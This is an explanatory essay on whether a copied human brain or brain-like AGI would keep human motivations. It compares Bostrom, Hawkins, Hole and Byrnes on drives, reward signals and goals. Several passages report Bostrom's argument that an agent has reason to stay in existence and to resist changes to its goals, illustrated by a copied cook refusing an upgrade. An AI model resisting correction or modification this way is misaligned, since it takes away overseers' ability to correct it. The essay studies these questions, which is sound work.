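# Whether a Copied Brain Would Keep Human Motivations, and What That Means for Safe Artificial General Intelligence

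## What copying a brain means, and what a motivation is

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in enough detail that a computer model of its parts would behave as that brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that it is a few decades away. The idea interests people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A machine with the architecture of a human brain might also want what humans want, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists that hope among the reasons people pursue emulation. Whether the machine would have human motivations depends on which parts of a brain produce them and whether the copy includes those parts.

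Suppose a team scans the brain of a forty-year-old woman who runs a restaurant kitchen, builds a model of it, gives the model a simulated body and runs it. The team then duplicates the file, deletes the hypothalamus and the amygdala (two small structures deep in the brain with large roles in hunger and fear) from the duplicate, and runs what remains. What would each version want?

The complete copy, if it is good enough, presumably wakes up wanting coffee and worrying about the evening's bookings. The reduced copy is harder to predict. It might want nothing, and answer questions about sauces without caring whether anyone eats. It might still want to cook, because forty years of learning have left that wish in the parts that remain. Or it might not work, since the hypothalamus helps keep a brain awake. People who argue about such cases often have in mind a different machine, one that starts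 out blank and learns roughly as a brain does, without being copied from a person.

### Emulating a mechanism, imitating a behaviour

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a *simulation* if, given the same inputs and starting conditions, it matches the outputs of the target system by whatever internal route. They call it an *emulation* if it arrives at those outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that also gives it a mathematical form. A system has a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and which produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

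x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Suppose another system has its own state and its own rules, *F* and *G*. It simulates the original if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Brains are probably chaotic, so any copy would soon diverge from its original and fail the strict standard. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow an emulation to diverge as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. That seems the right standard for motives. The copied cook may order turbot on a day when the original would have ordered cod, but she should still care whether the fish is fresh.

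Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. The same applies to wants. A model trained on a cook's diary can write "I'm starving" in the right places, but it contains no quantity that rises when the cook skips lunch and falls when she eats.

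Even specialists use the term "brain simulator" loosely. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he wrote that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. His criteria for emulation, which matter more here, are the same in both.

### Four kinds of copy

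In its first run, the team made an emulation of a *particular brain*, the cook's. Sandberg and Bostrom require that the activity of such an emulation resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that it retain most of the person's memories and skills. For an emulated animal, they suggest that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. This kind of copy is the most likely to keep the cook's own wishes.

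A *generic whole-brain model* reproduces a human brain, but not that of any particular person. It must have the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. Such a model would get hungry and, if it had company, would presumably grow attached to people. It would want to cook only if it acquired that desire through its upbringing.

A simulation based on a scan of someone's brain can be far from an emulation of that person. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, for about five minutes of biological time. According to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Nobody would expect the model to share his tastes, even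 though it has the right number of neurons and is based on his brain.

A *partial emulation* reproduces only some regions, cell properties or learning rules. The reduced copy of the cook is one, and so is a model with every neuron in place but no dopamine. A partial emulation can easily be labelled whole. Zanichelli and colleagues apply the term "whole brain" to any model that includes at least 90% of the neurons, and their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The reduced copy meets both definitions, because the cerebral cortex and cerebellum hold nearly all of a human brain's neurons, while the hypothalamus and amygdala together account for well under 1% of the neurons and less than 1% of the volume. The website's requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" (nearly all neurons, an accurate map of synapses, diverse cell types,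 at least simple spiking neurons, a realistic timescale) also leave out plasticity, the lasting change by which a brain learns, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* makes clear that a model can meet this minimum without being faithful. Still, a count of neurons is a poor guide to whether a copy has kept its motives. It is safer to check whether the model behaves as the brain would, which would reveal that the copied cook can never be hungry.

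*Brain-like AI* uses the brain's principles of learning and control without copying anyone's brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) treats it as a separate route to AGI, between whole brain emulation and systems that engineers design from scratch, and compares the safety of the three.

These four differ in how much their builders have to understand, which matters for motives. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulating a brain takes a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they change state, but relatively little insight into what any region is for. A team that copies everything will copy hunger too, even if no one knows how hunger works. Builders who copy only some regions, or only the principles, have to decide what to leave out and what to put in its place, and if they don't know where wants come from, they will make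 design errors.

### The parts of the brain in question

Six names recur throughout the debate.

- The **neocortex** is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick. It is central to perception, language and planning.
- The **basal ganglia** are clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that help to select which action, or which train of thought, goes ahead. Their main input station is the striatum.
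- The **amygdala** learns which sights, sounds and situations go with danger or reward, and sets off bodily reactions to them.
- The **hypothalamus** monitors the state of the body and regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sleep, sex and hormones.
- The **brainstem** joins the brain to the spinal cord. It runs breathing and heartbeat and contains many inborn reactions, such as vomiting.
- **Dopamine** is a chemical rather than a region. Cells in the upper brainstem release it into the striatum and cortex, and on the standard account its rises and dips mark outcomes that are better or worse than expected and so adjust what the brain learns.

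In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AGI, sorts brain regions by whether their content is learned or inborn. He groups the amygdala with the cortex, among the parts that learn, and the hypothalamus with the brainstem. So when the team deleted "the emotional parts" from the cook, it removed both learned and inborn parts. Byrnes concedes that his division resembles the popular theory that the brain is built in layers, with a reptile's brain at the bottom, emotions in the middle and reason on top, but he calls that theory rubbish. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all the supposed layers.

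Wants also depend on organs outside the skull. Hunger follows signals from the gut, blood and fat stores, which is why the team had to supply a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that the brain and *some* parts of the body will be enough.

### From hunger to a vocation

"Motivation" covers at least four things, and the cook's career contains all of them.

A *drive* is an innate tendency to seek or avoid something. According to Byrnes, when a body runs short of food, inborn circuits produce the sensation of hunger, begin to reward the cortex for obtaining food, reduce fertility and growth, and dull pain. These circuits work without any concept of soup or a restaurant.

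Suppose a four-year-old wanders into her grandmother's kitchen and gets a dumpling. A *reward signal* follows, which makes the thoughts and actions that led to the dumpling more likely in future, such as going to the kitchen, standing by the stove and asking nicely. This signal is a momentary event in the brain that trains the learner. The learner need not want the signal itself, just as the child did not want dopamine. But the signal does determine the direction of learning. Byrnes points out that the same algorithm becomes good at chess or Go depending on what its programmers reward. He suggests, admitting that he oversimplifies, that a human cortex and a squirrel's come to differ in a similar way, because the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

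By sixteen she wanted to be a cook. This is a *learned desire*, and it cannot be located in the hypothalamus, which cannot represent careers. Byrnes, whose own example is wanting to get out of debt, treats such explicit goals as joint products of innate drives and learned content, and several drives may be involved. Hunger brought her into the kitchen, but she probably stayed more because she enjoyed being praised by the people she fed. Some of her goals were only instrumental, meaning that she pursued them because they helped her reach other goals. For example, she wanted the catering certificate because employers asked for it.

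At thirty, with burns on her forearms and an offer of an office job, she asked herself whether the wish deserved the rest of her working life, and decided that feeding people well was worth doing. That is a *considered value*, a desire she has examined and would defend. It can overrule her other desires, so on a fast day she will cook for forty people and eat nothing, even though she is hungry.

Deleting the hypothalamus from the reduced copy removes the hunger drive and any reward for food that depended on it. It does not directly delete the wish to cook, which the brain stores largely in the synapses of other regions. It is an open question whether that wish would still move the model to act, and how long it would last without reward to renew it. What a blank artificial cortex would want is a separate question, because it never had a drive that could build such a wish. Evidence from adults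 with brain injuries therefore bears much more directly on the reduced copy than on the blank cortex.

### Three views

An AI system is *safe* if running it does not lead to serious harm, whether by accident or because of what the system tries to do. It is *aligned* if it tries to do what the people it acts for would, on reflection, want it to do.

Human motives do not guarantee either. The complete copy of the cook might be a decent person who has no interest in the team's questions and wants her restaurant back. Schons turned to emulation hoping that AI with human thought and behaviour built in would act more in line with human values. He writes in Asimov Press that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is advancing.

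One view is that a faithful copy of a whole brain keeps the original's motives. Writers on emulation have tended to assume this more than they argue for it. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) works on the assumption that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain and will therefore inherit the person's traits. The philosophical paper *Everything and More* likewise includes in the hypothesis that the copy replicates all the original's psychological features.

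Jeff Hawkins, the computer engineer and brain theorist who co-founded Numenta, is the best-known proponent of another view. He argues that a neocortex on its own models the world but has no goals. On his view, builders who copied the neocortex and left out the emotional regions would get an intelligent system with no goals of its own, and could give it any task they liked.

Byrnes holds the remaining view, that innate circuits beneath the cortex, which he calls the steering subsystem, determine which motivations the learning parts of the brain develop. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly contrasts the cortex, which begins a bit like an untrained neural network, with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which follow rules set by evolution. If that is right, a copy without the innate circuits would need a reward signal in their place, and Byrnes expects the result, by default,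 to be an AGI with radically non-human and dangerous motives rather than a neutral tool.

These views overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Byrnes's account is consistent with the claim that a complete copy of a brain keeps its motives, since the copy includes the steering circuits. He and Hawkins also divide the brain in a similar way. They disagree about whether a cortex without drives could become intelligent at all. Byrnes thinks that a learner starting from nothing probably needs at least innate curiosity, and perhaps an innate attraction to human faces and speech, to learn anything useful. If he is right, builders cannot make a cortex intelligent without choosing some drives for it.

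Researchers have not settled how much of motivation comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem and how much from regions that learn. They also disagree about whether a map of neurons and synapses can capture a motive if it omits the chemistry that modulates them. A copy that kept human motives intact would have jealousy and the desire for status as well as sympathy, and its owners could speed it up or duplicate it.

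## The view that a faithful copy of a whole brain keeps human motives

Writers who expect a copied brain to keep its owner's motives seldom spell out why, but the reasoning is short:

1. The causal organisation of a person's brain produces that person's motives. (By causal organisation they mean the brain's parts, the state each part is in, and the rules by which the parts change one another.)
2. A faithful emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain it copies.
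3. So a faithful emulation has the same motives, whether or not anyone understands how the brain produces them.

The copied cook would want to feed people because the mechanisms that made the original cook want to also run in the copy, not because she is intelligent enough to see the point of it.

That is an advantage if intelligence brings no particular motives with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines a highly intelligent machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who look like opposites to us, are close neighbours. Engineers who want a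 humanlike mind can try to work out how to design one, or they can start from an existing human mind.

If Bostrom is wrong, and enough intelligence produces good motives by itself, the argument for copying still holds. It matters less, though, because other sufficiently intelligent machines would acquire good motives too.

### Values that nobody has to write down

Suppose that instead of copying the cook, the team programs a kitchen manager with her values, starting with "feed people well". They would also have to specify that "well" doesn't mean as much as people can hold, that the old man at table six should get less salt than he asks for, and that a fire in the chip pan takes priority over all of this. The cook couldn't give them the full list, because she knows most of it only when a case comes up. An emulation doesn't need the list, because it includes whatever in her brain settles those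 cases.

The prospect of keeping human motives is most of the appeal of brain copying for people who work on AI safety. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that calculates digits of pi forever than one with human-like values and dispositions. He gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. One is design, since a machine can be expected to pursue a goal if its designers are competent enough to give it a lasting one. Another is that it can be expected to seek whatever helps with nearly any goal, such as staying in existence, though this doesn't reveal its final goal. The third is inheritance from a human, which offers a prediction about final goals that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at designing them.

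In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds a practical advantage of copying brains. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose carefully whom to copy and set up institutions whose incentives work on the copies. This also works only if the copies inherit human motives, since an offer of two free evenings a week would motivate the copied cook only if she wants evenings off. Salamon also reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. The poll is evidence that the hope was common, but of little more, because the participants had come to a meeting about such technologies and safety covers more than motives.

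### What the main statements claim

The last part of the argument, that people can copy a brain without understanding it, comes from Sandberg and Bostrom. Their roadmap is about whether emulation is feasible, and the workshop behind it deliberately set aside ethics, personal identity and the theory of mind. Their criterion for emulating an individual does not include values, unless values count among the correct responses it requires.

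But their reason for thinking a brain can be copied without being understood, that behaviour emerges from the low-level properties of its parts, also applies to motives. Their example is the rhythm of groups of cells firing in step, which may be how the brain ties the features of an object together. If the rhythm emerges from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce it, even though nobody programmed it in. By the same argument, if a craving for salt emerges from those properties, the simulation will produce that too.

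In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that whole brain emulations would at least be more likely to have human-like motivations than to value only paperclips or digits of pi. He adds that this "might or might not be reassuring", depending on one's view of human nature. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces both remarks. Later in the book, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, he lists the inheritance of human values as a supposed benefit of emulation but immediately questions it, because keeping those values might require a more exact copy than making a useful worker would, and human nature might be a poor template anyway.

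The remark most often attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, is similar in strength. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* reports that he has argued that emulations are probably safer, even if they are unlikely. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes a favourable view of the finished copy; its complaint is about the half-finished work that would come first.

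The words "might", "more likely" and "probably" make a weaker claim than the numbered conclusion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are comparing emulation with an AI whose goals engineers have to design, and even an imperfect copy could have more humanlike motives than that AI. A copied cook whose affections had dulled a little would still be much more like a person than the sand-counter is, but so would a copy that lost its sympathy and kept its resentments.

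### Whether the brain's organisation produces motives

People who believe in an immaterial soul may doubt the first premise, and so may people who think a computer could never feel anything. The second objection does less damage to the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom regard physicalism, the view that everything mental depends on the physical, as convenient for their project but not necessary. They need no strong metaphysical assumptions until they ask whether an emulation has experiences. A copy that seeks food when its supply runs short, and gives up other things to get it, has a hunger drive. The copy may have no experiences, and some philosophers would then deny that it really wants anything, but it would still seek food.

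The soul is more of a problem if it affects neurons in ways that no computer could calculate. Sandberg and Bostrom have to assume that brain activity is computable, or that any uncomputable parts make no difference to behaviour. Nobody has proved this, but they suggest that emulation would itself be a test, since an accurate copy should show major discrepancies if the assumption were false.

A less familiar difficulty is that "I" refers to someone different when the copy thinks it. The cook thinks "I want to run that restaurant", and the copy, with the same organisation, thinks the same, but each wants to run it herself. Likewise, the original wants the original to survive, and the copy wants the copy to survive. Their motives are the same in the sense that each would think and act alike in the same position, but they conflict in what they aim to bring about.

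This difficulty does not arise for wishes that do not mention the wisher, such as the wish that people in the town eat decently. A safety researcher therefore has better reason to hope that the copy will keep the cook's concern for other people than that it will look after the cook's own interests. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a related question, whether the original should regard the copy as a continuation of herself, as a separate and partly philosophical criterion of success, and the argument about motives does not depend on the answer.

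### What "faithful" has to carry

The second premise is true by definition, because a copy that lacked part of the organisation behind some motive would not be faithful with respect to that motive. But it may be impossible to build a faithful copy, or a team may mistakenly believe it has built one.

Whether anyone can build a faithful copy of a brain depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, which means that the fine detail of a system stops mattering above a certain scale. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following its individual atoms. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. If brains have scale separation, a copy can ignore everything below some level and still have the right causal organisation. Otherwise, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation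 is infeasible. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants guessed that the level needed to emulate brains in general lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Motives might need more detail than other things do, because, as Sandberg and Bostrom also point out, different parts of one system can require different levels of detail.

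They acknowledge a limit to their claim that a team can copy what it does not understand. The team must understand enough to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result. Suppose the cook's patience with apprentices depends partly on a slow chemical signal that the scan does not record. The team need not know how the chemical makes her patient, but somebody has to know that the scan should include it. Otherwise the copy will have every neuron in place but be less patient than she is, and no error message will alert the team.

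Any real copy would also be approximate, and the argument is only that the *same* organisation gives the same motives. Applying it to a real machine requires the further assumption that small errors in organisation cause only small errors in motive. People's values survive fevers, hangovers and sleepless nights, which gives this assumption some support. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, but a single decision can change without any change in what the animal wants.

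Bostrom's own comparison of Hannah Arendt's brain with Benny Hill's is more worrying. He suggests that if you saw the two side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose, but he concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can be functionally profound. The small differences between these brains include whatever led Arendt to write *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and Hill to make *The Benny Hill Show*. A copy with errors of that size could easily stay within the human range but fail to reproduce the particular person.

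This makes it hard to know when a copy is good enough. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria is that an emulation can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in some human job. At the limit, it would pass a personalised Turing test, in which outsiders who know the person cannot tell the copy's answers from the original's. Bostrom's doubt about useful workers applies even to a copy that does both. The copied cook might run a Friday service and convince her fishmonger that she is the original, while caring less than she used to about the people she feeds.

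It seems plausible that a gross copying error, such as a wrong model of how every synapse behaves, would probably spoil the cook's knife work along with her kindness, because skill and motive run on the same kinds of cell and the same chemistry. This is much less convincing for narrow errors. Many excellent cooks care very little about their customers, and their brains work perfectly well, so competence at the job cannot show that the copy has kept this cook's kindness.

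### Motives at the moment of starting

Even if both premises hold and the team has a faithful copy, the argument shows only that the copy starts with the cook's motives and then changes as she would have changed if she had received the same inputs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, a perfect scan captures her state at the moment of scanning, *x*(0), and her rule of change, *f*, but it cannot capture the copy's future inputs, *I*.

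For the motives to last, the copy must be faithful, meaning that it has the right starting state and rule. It also needs the kind of inputs that would have kept the cook recognisably herself, and its owners must leave the rule alone. Bostrom raises the same concerns about inheritance when he warns that the agent's goals could easily become corrupted during uploading, later operation or enhancement.

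It is easy to underrate how much a copy's motives depend on the inputs to her brain. If the team saves computing time by fixing the signal from the simulated stomach at "full", the copy has every circuit for hunger but never gets hungry. If they fix it at "empty", she can think about little except food. Her brain's organisation at the start is the same in both cases.

The cook's learned desires need inputs that no organ can supply, such as customers, colleagues and fish. If the team leaves her alone in an empty white room for what feels to her like a year, we should expect the isolation to affect her as it would have affected the original, because a faithful copy has no extra protection against it.

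Modifying the copy also breaks the argument, because once engineers change the rule *f* to make the copy cleverer, the second premise no longer applies to it. Bostrom says that an enhanced emulation *might* retain some of its motivations. If it does, it must be for some other reason, and he suggests a possible one elsewhere in the same paper. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has reason to resist changes to them. The copied cook might refuse an upgrade that would leave her indifferent to food. But Bostrom also observes that humans often seem happy to let their goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are, and a copied human would presumably do the same.

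### Copying the architecture and no particular person

A weaker version of the view does not require scanning anyone's brain. Builders would copy the functional architecture of the whole brain, meaning what its regions do and how they work together, and the machine would then learn for itself.

The best-known programme of this kind is described in *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021). Yamakawa points out that builders can combine machine learning and other mechanisms in so many ways that it is hard to find a combination that gives AGI. He proposes limiting the search to designs that resemble the brain, since it is an existing model of general intelligence. This is a reason to expect such a machine to be intelligent, but it leaves open what the machine would want.

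In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), Yamakawa described the wider mission of his organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, as making "human-friendly" AGI a public good through open collaboration on an architecture modelled after the brain. Friendliness is the purpose, but the mission statement contains no claim that the architecture will produce it.

Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly (2017) come closer to such a claim. They discuss what they call neuromorphic AGI, a machine that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argue that it is appropriate and even crucial to reason about the behaviour and safety of this kind of machine, unlike others, as if it were human. According to a summary of their paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, posted on Hugging Face, they also dispute the charge that neuromorphic AGI is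 inherently more dangerous than other kinds.

This can be reconciled with Bostrom's warning against expecting human passions in machines. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. But Bostrom allows that an alien which had evolved might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and that a social one might care about its reputation. Such an alien would have acquired those motives roughly as we did, whereas an AI that engineers write from scratch has no such history. The machine that Jilk and colleagues have in mind gets its human traits through its builders' choices, so reasoning about it as if it were human is sound for the traits the builders copied and a guess for the rest. Eth describes neuromorphic AGI as based only "loosely" on the principles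 of the human brain, and the looser the copy, the less the argument from causal organisation applies to it.

Jilk and colleagues explore the idea that a machine may need basic drives that promote social interaction in order to develop its cognitive abilities, and that efforts to make it friendly to people might focus on these drives. If the machine would learn badly without such drives, builders would have a practical reason to include them.

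Even with those drives, a machine built under the weaker version would have a human architecture but nothing that one person's life has put into her brain, such as the cook's memories of her grandmother's kitchen. Somebody would have to bring it up. The builders would also lose Salamon's advantage of choosing whom to copy. They could ask the cook's staff how she behaves under pressure, but a machine that has not yet been brought up has no record to check. One advantage is that the machine would not want a previous life back, as a copy of the cook would want her restaurant back.

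The argument from causal organisation implies that a copy would keep even motives that nobody understands, but only if the brain is copied at a fine scale. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a team tends to need radically more understanding as the model becomes coarser. In a model of whole regions, each area is a functional module, and the builders have to know what each module is for. John Fiala, a participant in their workshop, thought that capturing an individual brain would require at least a network of spiking neurons.

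An engineer who builds a human brain architecture region by region will eventually reach the hypothalamus and look up its function. If it is listed as regulating temperature, thirst and hunger, and the machine has no body, leaving it out will seem like good engineering.

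## The view that a copied neocortex without the emotional regions has no goals

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex, which he calls the new brain, and everything else, which he calls the old brain. In his view, the neocortex produces almost all of what we call intelligence and the old brain supplies hunger, fear and aggression, so a machine built from a copied neocortex could see, talk and plan without wanting anything. He argues that leaving out the old brain is good engineering whether or not the machine has a body.

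Taken literally, this view also applies to the reduced copy of the cook, which would still know how to run a restaurant but would no longer want to. But the machine Hawkins wants to build starts out blank.

### The neocortex as a map

Hawkins bases his claim on a theory of what the neocortex does. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that its circuitry looks much the same in the regions for vision, touch and language, and proposed that evolution enlarged it by repeating one unit. Hawkins calls this unit a cortical column. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, a 2025 podcast conversation, he says a human brain has about 150,000 of them, each roughly the size of a grain of rice.

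In Hawkins's theory, a column learns through movement. As a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, a column tracks the finger's location on the cup and combines it with what the finger feels to build a model of the cup's shape. Hawkins calls the system of locations a *reference frame*. Columns also learn how things behave, for example that a stapler opens on its hinge. He thinks the same mechanism handles abstract subjects such as mathematics.

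If that is what a neocortex does, it resembles a map. A street map can help an ambulance driver find the hospital or a burglar find the bank, but the map has no goal of reaching either. Hawkins says the neocortex likewise has no goals, and gives an example of how the old brain supplies them. When the old brain registers hunger, the neocortex recalls two places that had food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex represents the tigers without caring about them, but the old brain associates them with danger and releases chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field. An aggressive old brain and a benevolent one could use the same map for opposite purposes.

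He concludes that a machine will have motives only if its designers deliberately add them. He expects designers to do so because, for example, people who send robots to build a habitat on Mars will want them to work rather than sit idle. So he thinks useful machines will have goals, namely the ones their designers chose.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cleverness alone would make a machine want to dominate people. Modelling cups and staplers does not produce a desire for status. Hawkins says on the podcast that Bostrom is badly wrong about superintelligence, but Bostrom would agree with him on this point, since he also holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

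But a neocortex does more than a paper map. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-wrote, describes the neocortex's repeating unit as a semi-independent sensorimotor module, and Hawkins says that every column, as far as anyone knows, has a motor output. A satellite navigator is a closer comparison. The driver enters the destination, and the navigator works out a route and finds another if a road is closed. This comparison keeps Hawkins's point that the destination comes from outside, but it also suggests that a neocortex with a destination will set itself many smaller ones on the way.

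### From emotions to goals

K. J. Hole, a computer scientist, thought that Hawkins had claimed this without fully arguing for it. In 2023 he supplied a longer argument in the journal *AI and Ethics*:

1. Emotions originate outside the neocortex.
2. The neocortex needs emotions in order to form goals and to reach them.
3. So a neocortex isolated from the emotional regions forms no goals.

Hole bases the first premise on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced seven basic emotions to circuits beneath the cortex. He treats social emotions such as shame and compassion as learned combinations of the basic ones.

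The second premise is harder to support, and Hole admits that his neuroscientific evidence for it is indirect. Part of it comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients whose emotions had weakened drastically after brain damage. They kept most of their intellect but made disastrous decisions, and often could not decide at all. Hole infers that people need emotions to reach personal and social goals, and therefore probably to form them. The cases suggest that people need emotion to choose well, but they are much weaker evidence that people need it to have goals, because a man who loses his savings in a foolish venture still had a goal. Damasio's best-known patients also had damage to the frontal cortex, so their cases cannot show what an intact cortex would do alone.

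Hole adds three cases that readers can try with virtual-reality goggles. In the first, someone watches a climber cross an overhang without ropes, feels fascination and dread, and wants to keep watching. In the second, a gamer who is elated at winning battles wants to keep playing. Both then meditate until the feelings fade, and find that the desire has faded too. In the third, someone plans to ride a virtual roller coaster to the end, but begins to feel sick and takes off the goggles halfway. Hole reports no participants or measurements, so these are illustrations rather than experiments in the usual sense.

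Even if all three go as he describes, they show only that some feelings are enough to create or end a goal. His conclusion requires that no goal can arise without a feeling, but they don't rule out other sources of goals.

Hole tries to close the gap by saying that "at least one emotion is necessary for a goal" is equivalent to "a neocortex without emotions has no goals", and then arguing for the second statement. But the second statement is the conclusion he set out to prove. He supports it by again using Hawkins's theory that columns contain reference frames, reference frames are like maps, and maps have no goals. The premises about emotion therefore add little, and the argument is about as strong as the comparison with a map.

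Hole also makes a claim about subgoals that matters for safety. When a neocortex works through a mathematical problem, it moves from one location in a reference frame to the next. Hole says these locations are partial results, not subgoals, because the neocortex did not set them in advance.

Hawkins founded the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit, to turn his theory into working software, and its engineers describe a system that does form goals. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a thread on the project's forum, explains that every cortex-like module contains a "Goal-State Generator", which the engineers speculate may correspond to layer 5 of a cortical column. To make coffee, for instance, the system uses separate modules for the day's plan, the layout of the kitchen, the coffee machine and its power button, bringing in each one when it needs it. Hawkins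 can accept this, because someone still has to supply the goal of making coffee. It is harder for Hole to accept, because he hopes to avoid the risks of subgoals by using a cortex that doesn't form them.

### A tool with two goals

Hole's proposed machine also has goals but no emotions. It has an artificial neocortex without the emotional regions, and its designers give it the permanent goals of learning about the world and answering users' questions. They have to build these goals into the machine outside the artificial neocortex because, according to Hole, the neocortex can't produce them.

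To make the tool learn, they program in curiosity. A novelty detector, which might count how often the tool has had each experience, directs it towards what is new. A monitor tracks whether the tool's predictions are improving, so that the tool gives up on things it can't learn, and a timer stops it working forever on a question it can't answer. The tool explores by moving its own sensors and effectors. After years with human teachers, it becomes an expert in a single field, such as medicine or law.

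Hole accepts that the artificial neocortex would need something like emotional signals to choose between options. He considers generating them inside the tool but thinks this would be difficult, and dangerous if the tool developed emotions that led to bad goals. Instead, the tool asks its users what they prefer whenever it is unsure, so their emotions provide the signals. People evaluate its answers before acting on them and supervise what follows. They can also switch it off, because it has no wish to continue.

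These precautions are sensible, but the curiosity mechanism is effectively a drive, because it is innate and makes the tool seek something. Hole has therefore designed a machine with one carefully chosen drive and a standing instruction, and its safety depends on how good both are. He expects the tool to resolve inconsistencies in its models by experiment. In a hospital, it might learn a great deal from giving patients unusual doses. A doctor would presumably stop it, but its safety would then depend on the doctor.

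Hole also warns that a tool may learn undesirable "unintentional" goals from its teachers, and that repeated testing may miss some of them. He wants experts to keep testing the tools after release with malicious questions and altered data, and to use only a few tools so that they can watch each one closely. This is good advice if the tool can acquire goals, but Hole's main argument is that it can't. The designers wrote its goals outside the artificial neocortex, so any goals it learned from its teachers would presumably be in the neocortex, the part that learns.

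### The component that judges plans

In a 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex runs a general learning algorithm and that goals are separate from intelligence. He was once attracted to the idea of a cortex with no reward signal as a safe tool, but gave it up, partly because he came to doubt that it would be very competent and partly because he thinks people want robots that do things and won't settle for less.

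Byrnes's disagreement with Hawkins begins with the example of the hungry brain and the tigers, in which the neocortex proposes plans and something else approves or rejects them. Byrnes calls this other component the Judge, and thinks that any machine that pursues goals needs one. On this view, Hawkins's Mars robots will have a judge that somehow favours building a habitat over lying in the sun, and the engineers will have to work out what code to write for it.

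The engineers might make the judge intelligent, so that it understands what a habitat is and whether a plan will produce a good one. But then the judge needs motives of its own, or it has no reason to judge in our favour, so the engineers have the same problem with the judge. Alternatively, they might write a fairly simple program, but it would not understand the world, so it could only apply a rough approximation of what they want.

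Byrnes works through how a simple judge could guide a clever cortex at all. To build the habitat, the robot needs a machine that makes oxygen. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there is no lubricant. The robot's cortex begins to think of substitutes. The judge has to approve the promising ideas and reject the others, although it has no idea what a lubricant is. Byrnes's solution is for it to work backwards:

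1. The judge starts out with a high value for the pattern of cortical activity that represents a finished habitat. (Byrnes says he doesn't know how engineers would arrange even this.)
2. The cortex imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a habitat. The judge then stores a high value for the "oxygen machine" pattern too.
3. The same thing happens with the gear and then with the lubricant, until the judge has a long list of valued patterns, none of which it understands.

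He thinks that the human brain does something similar.

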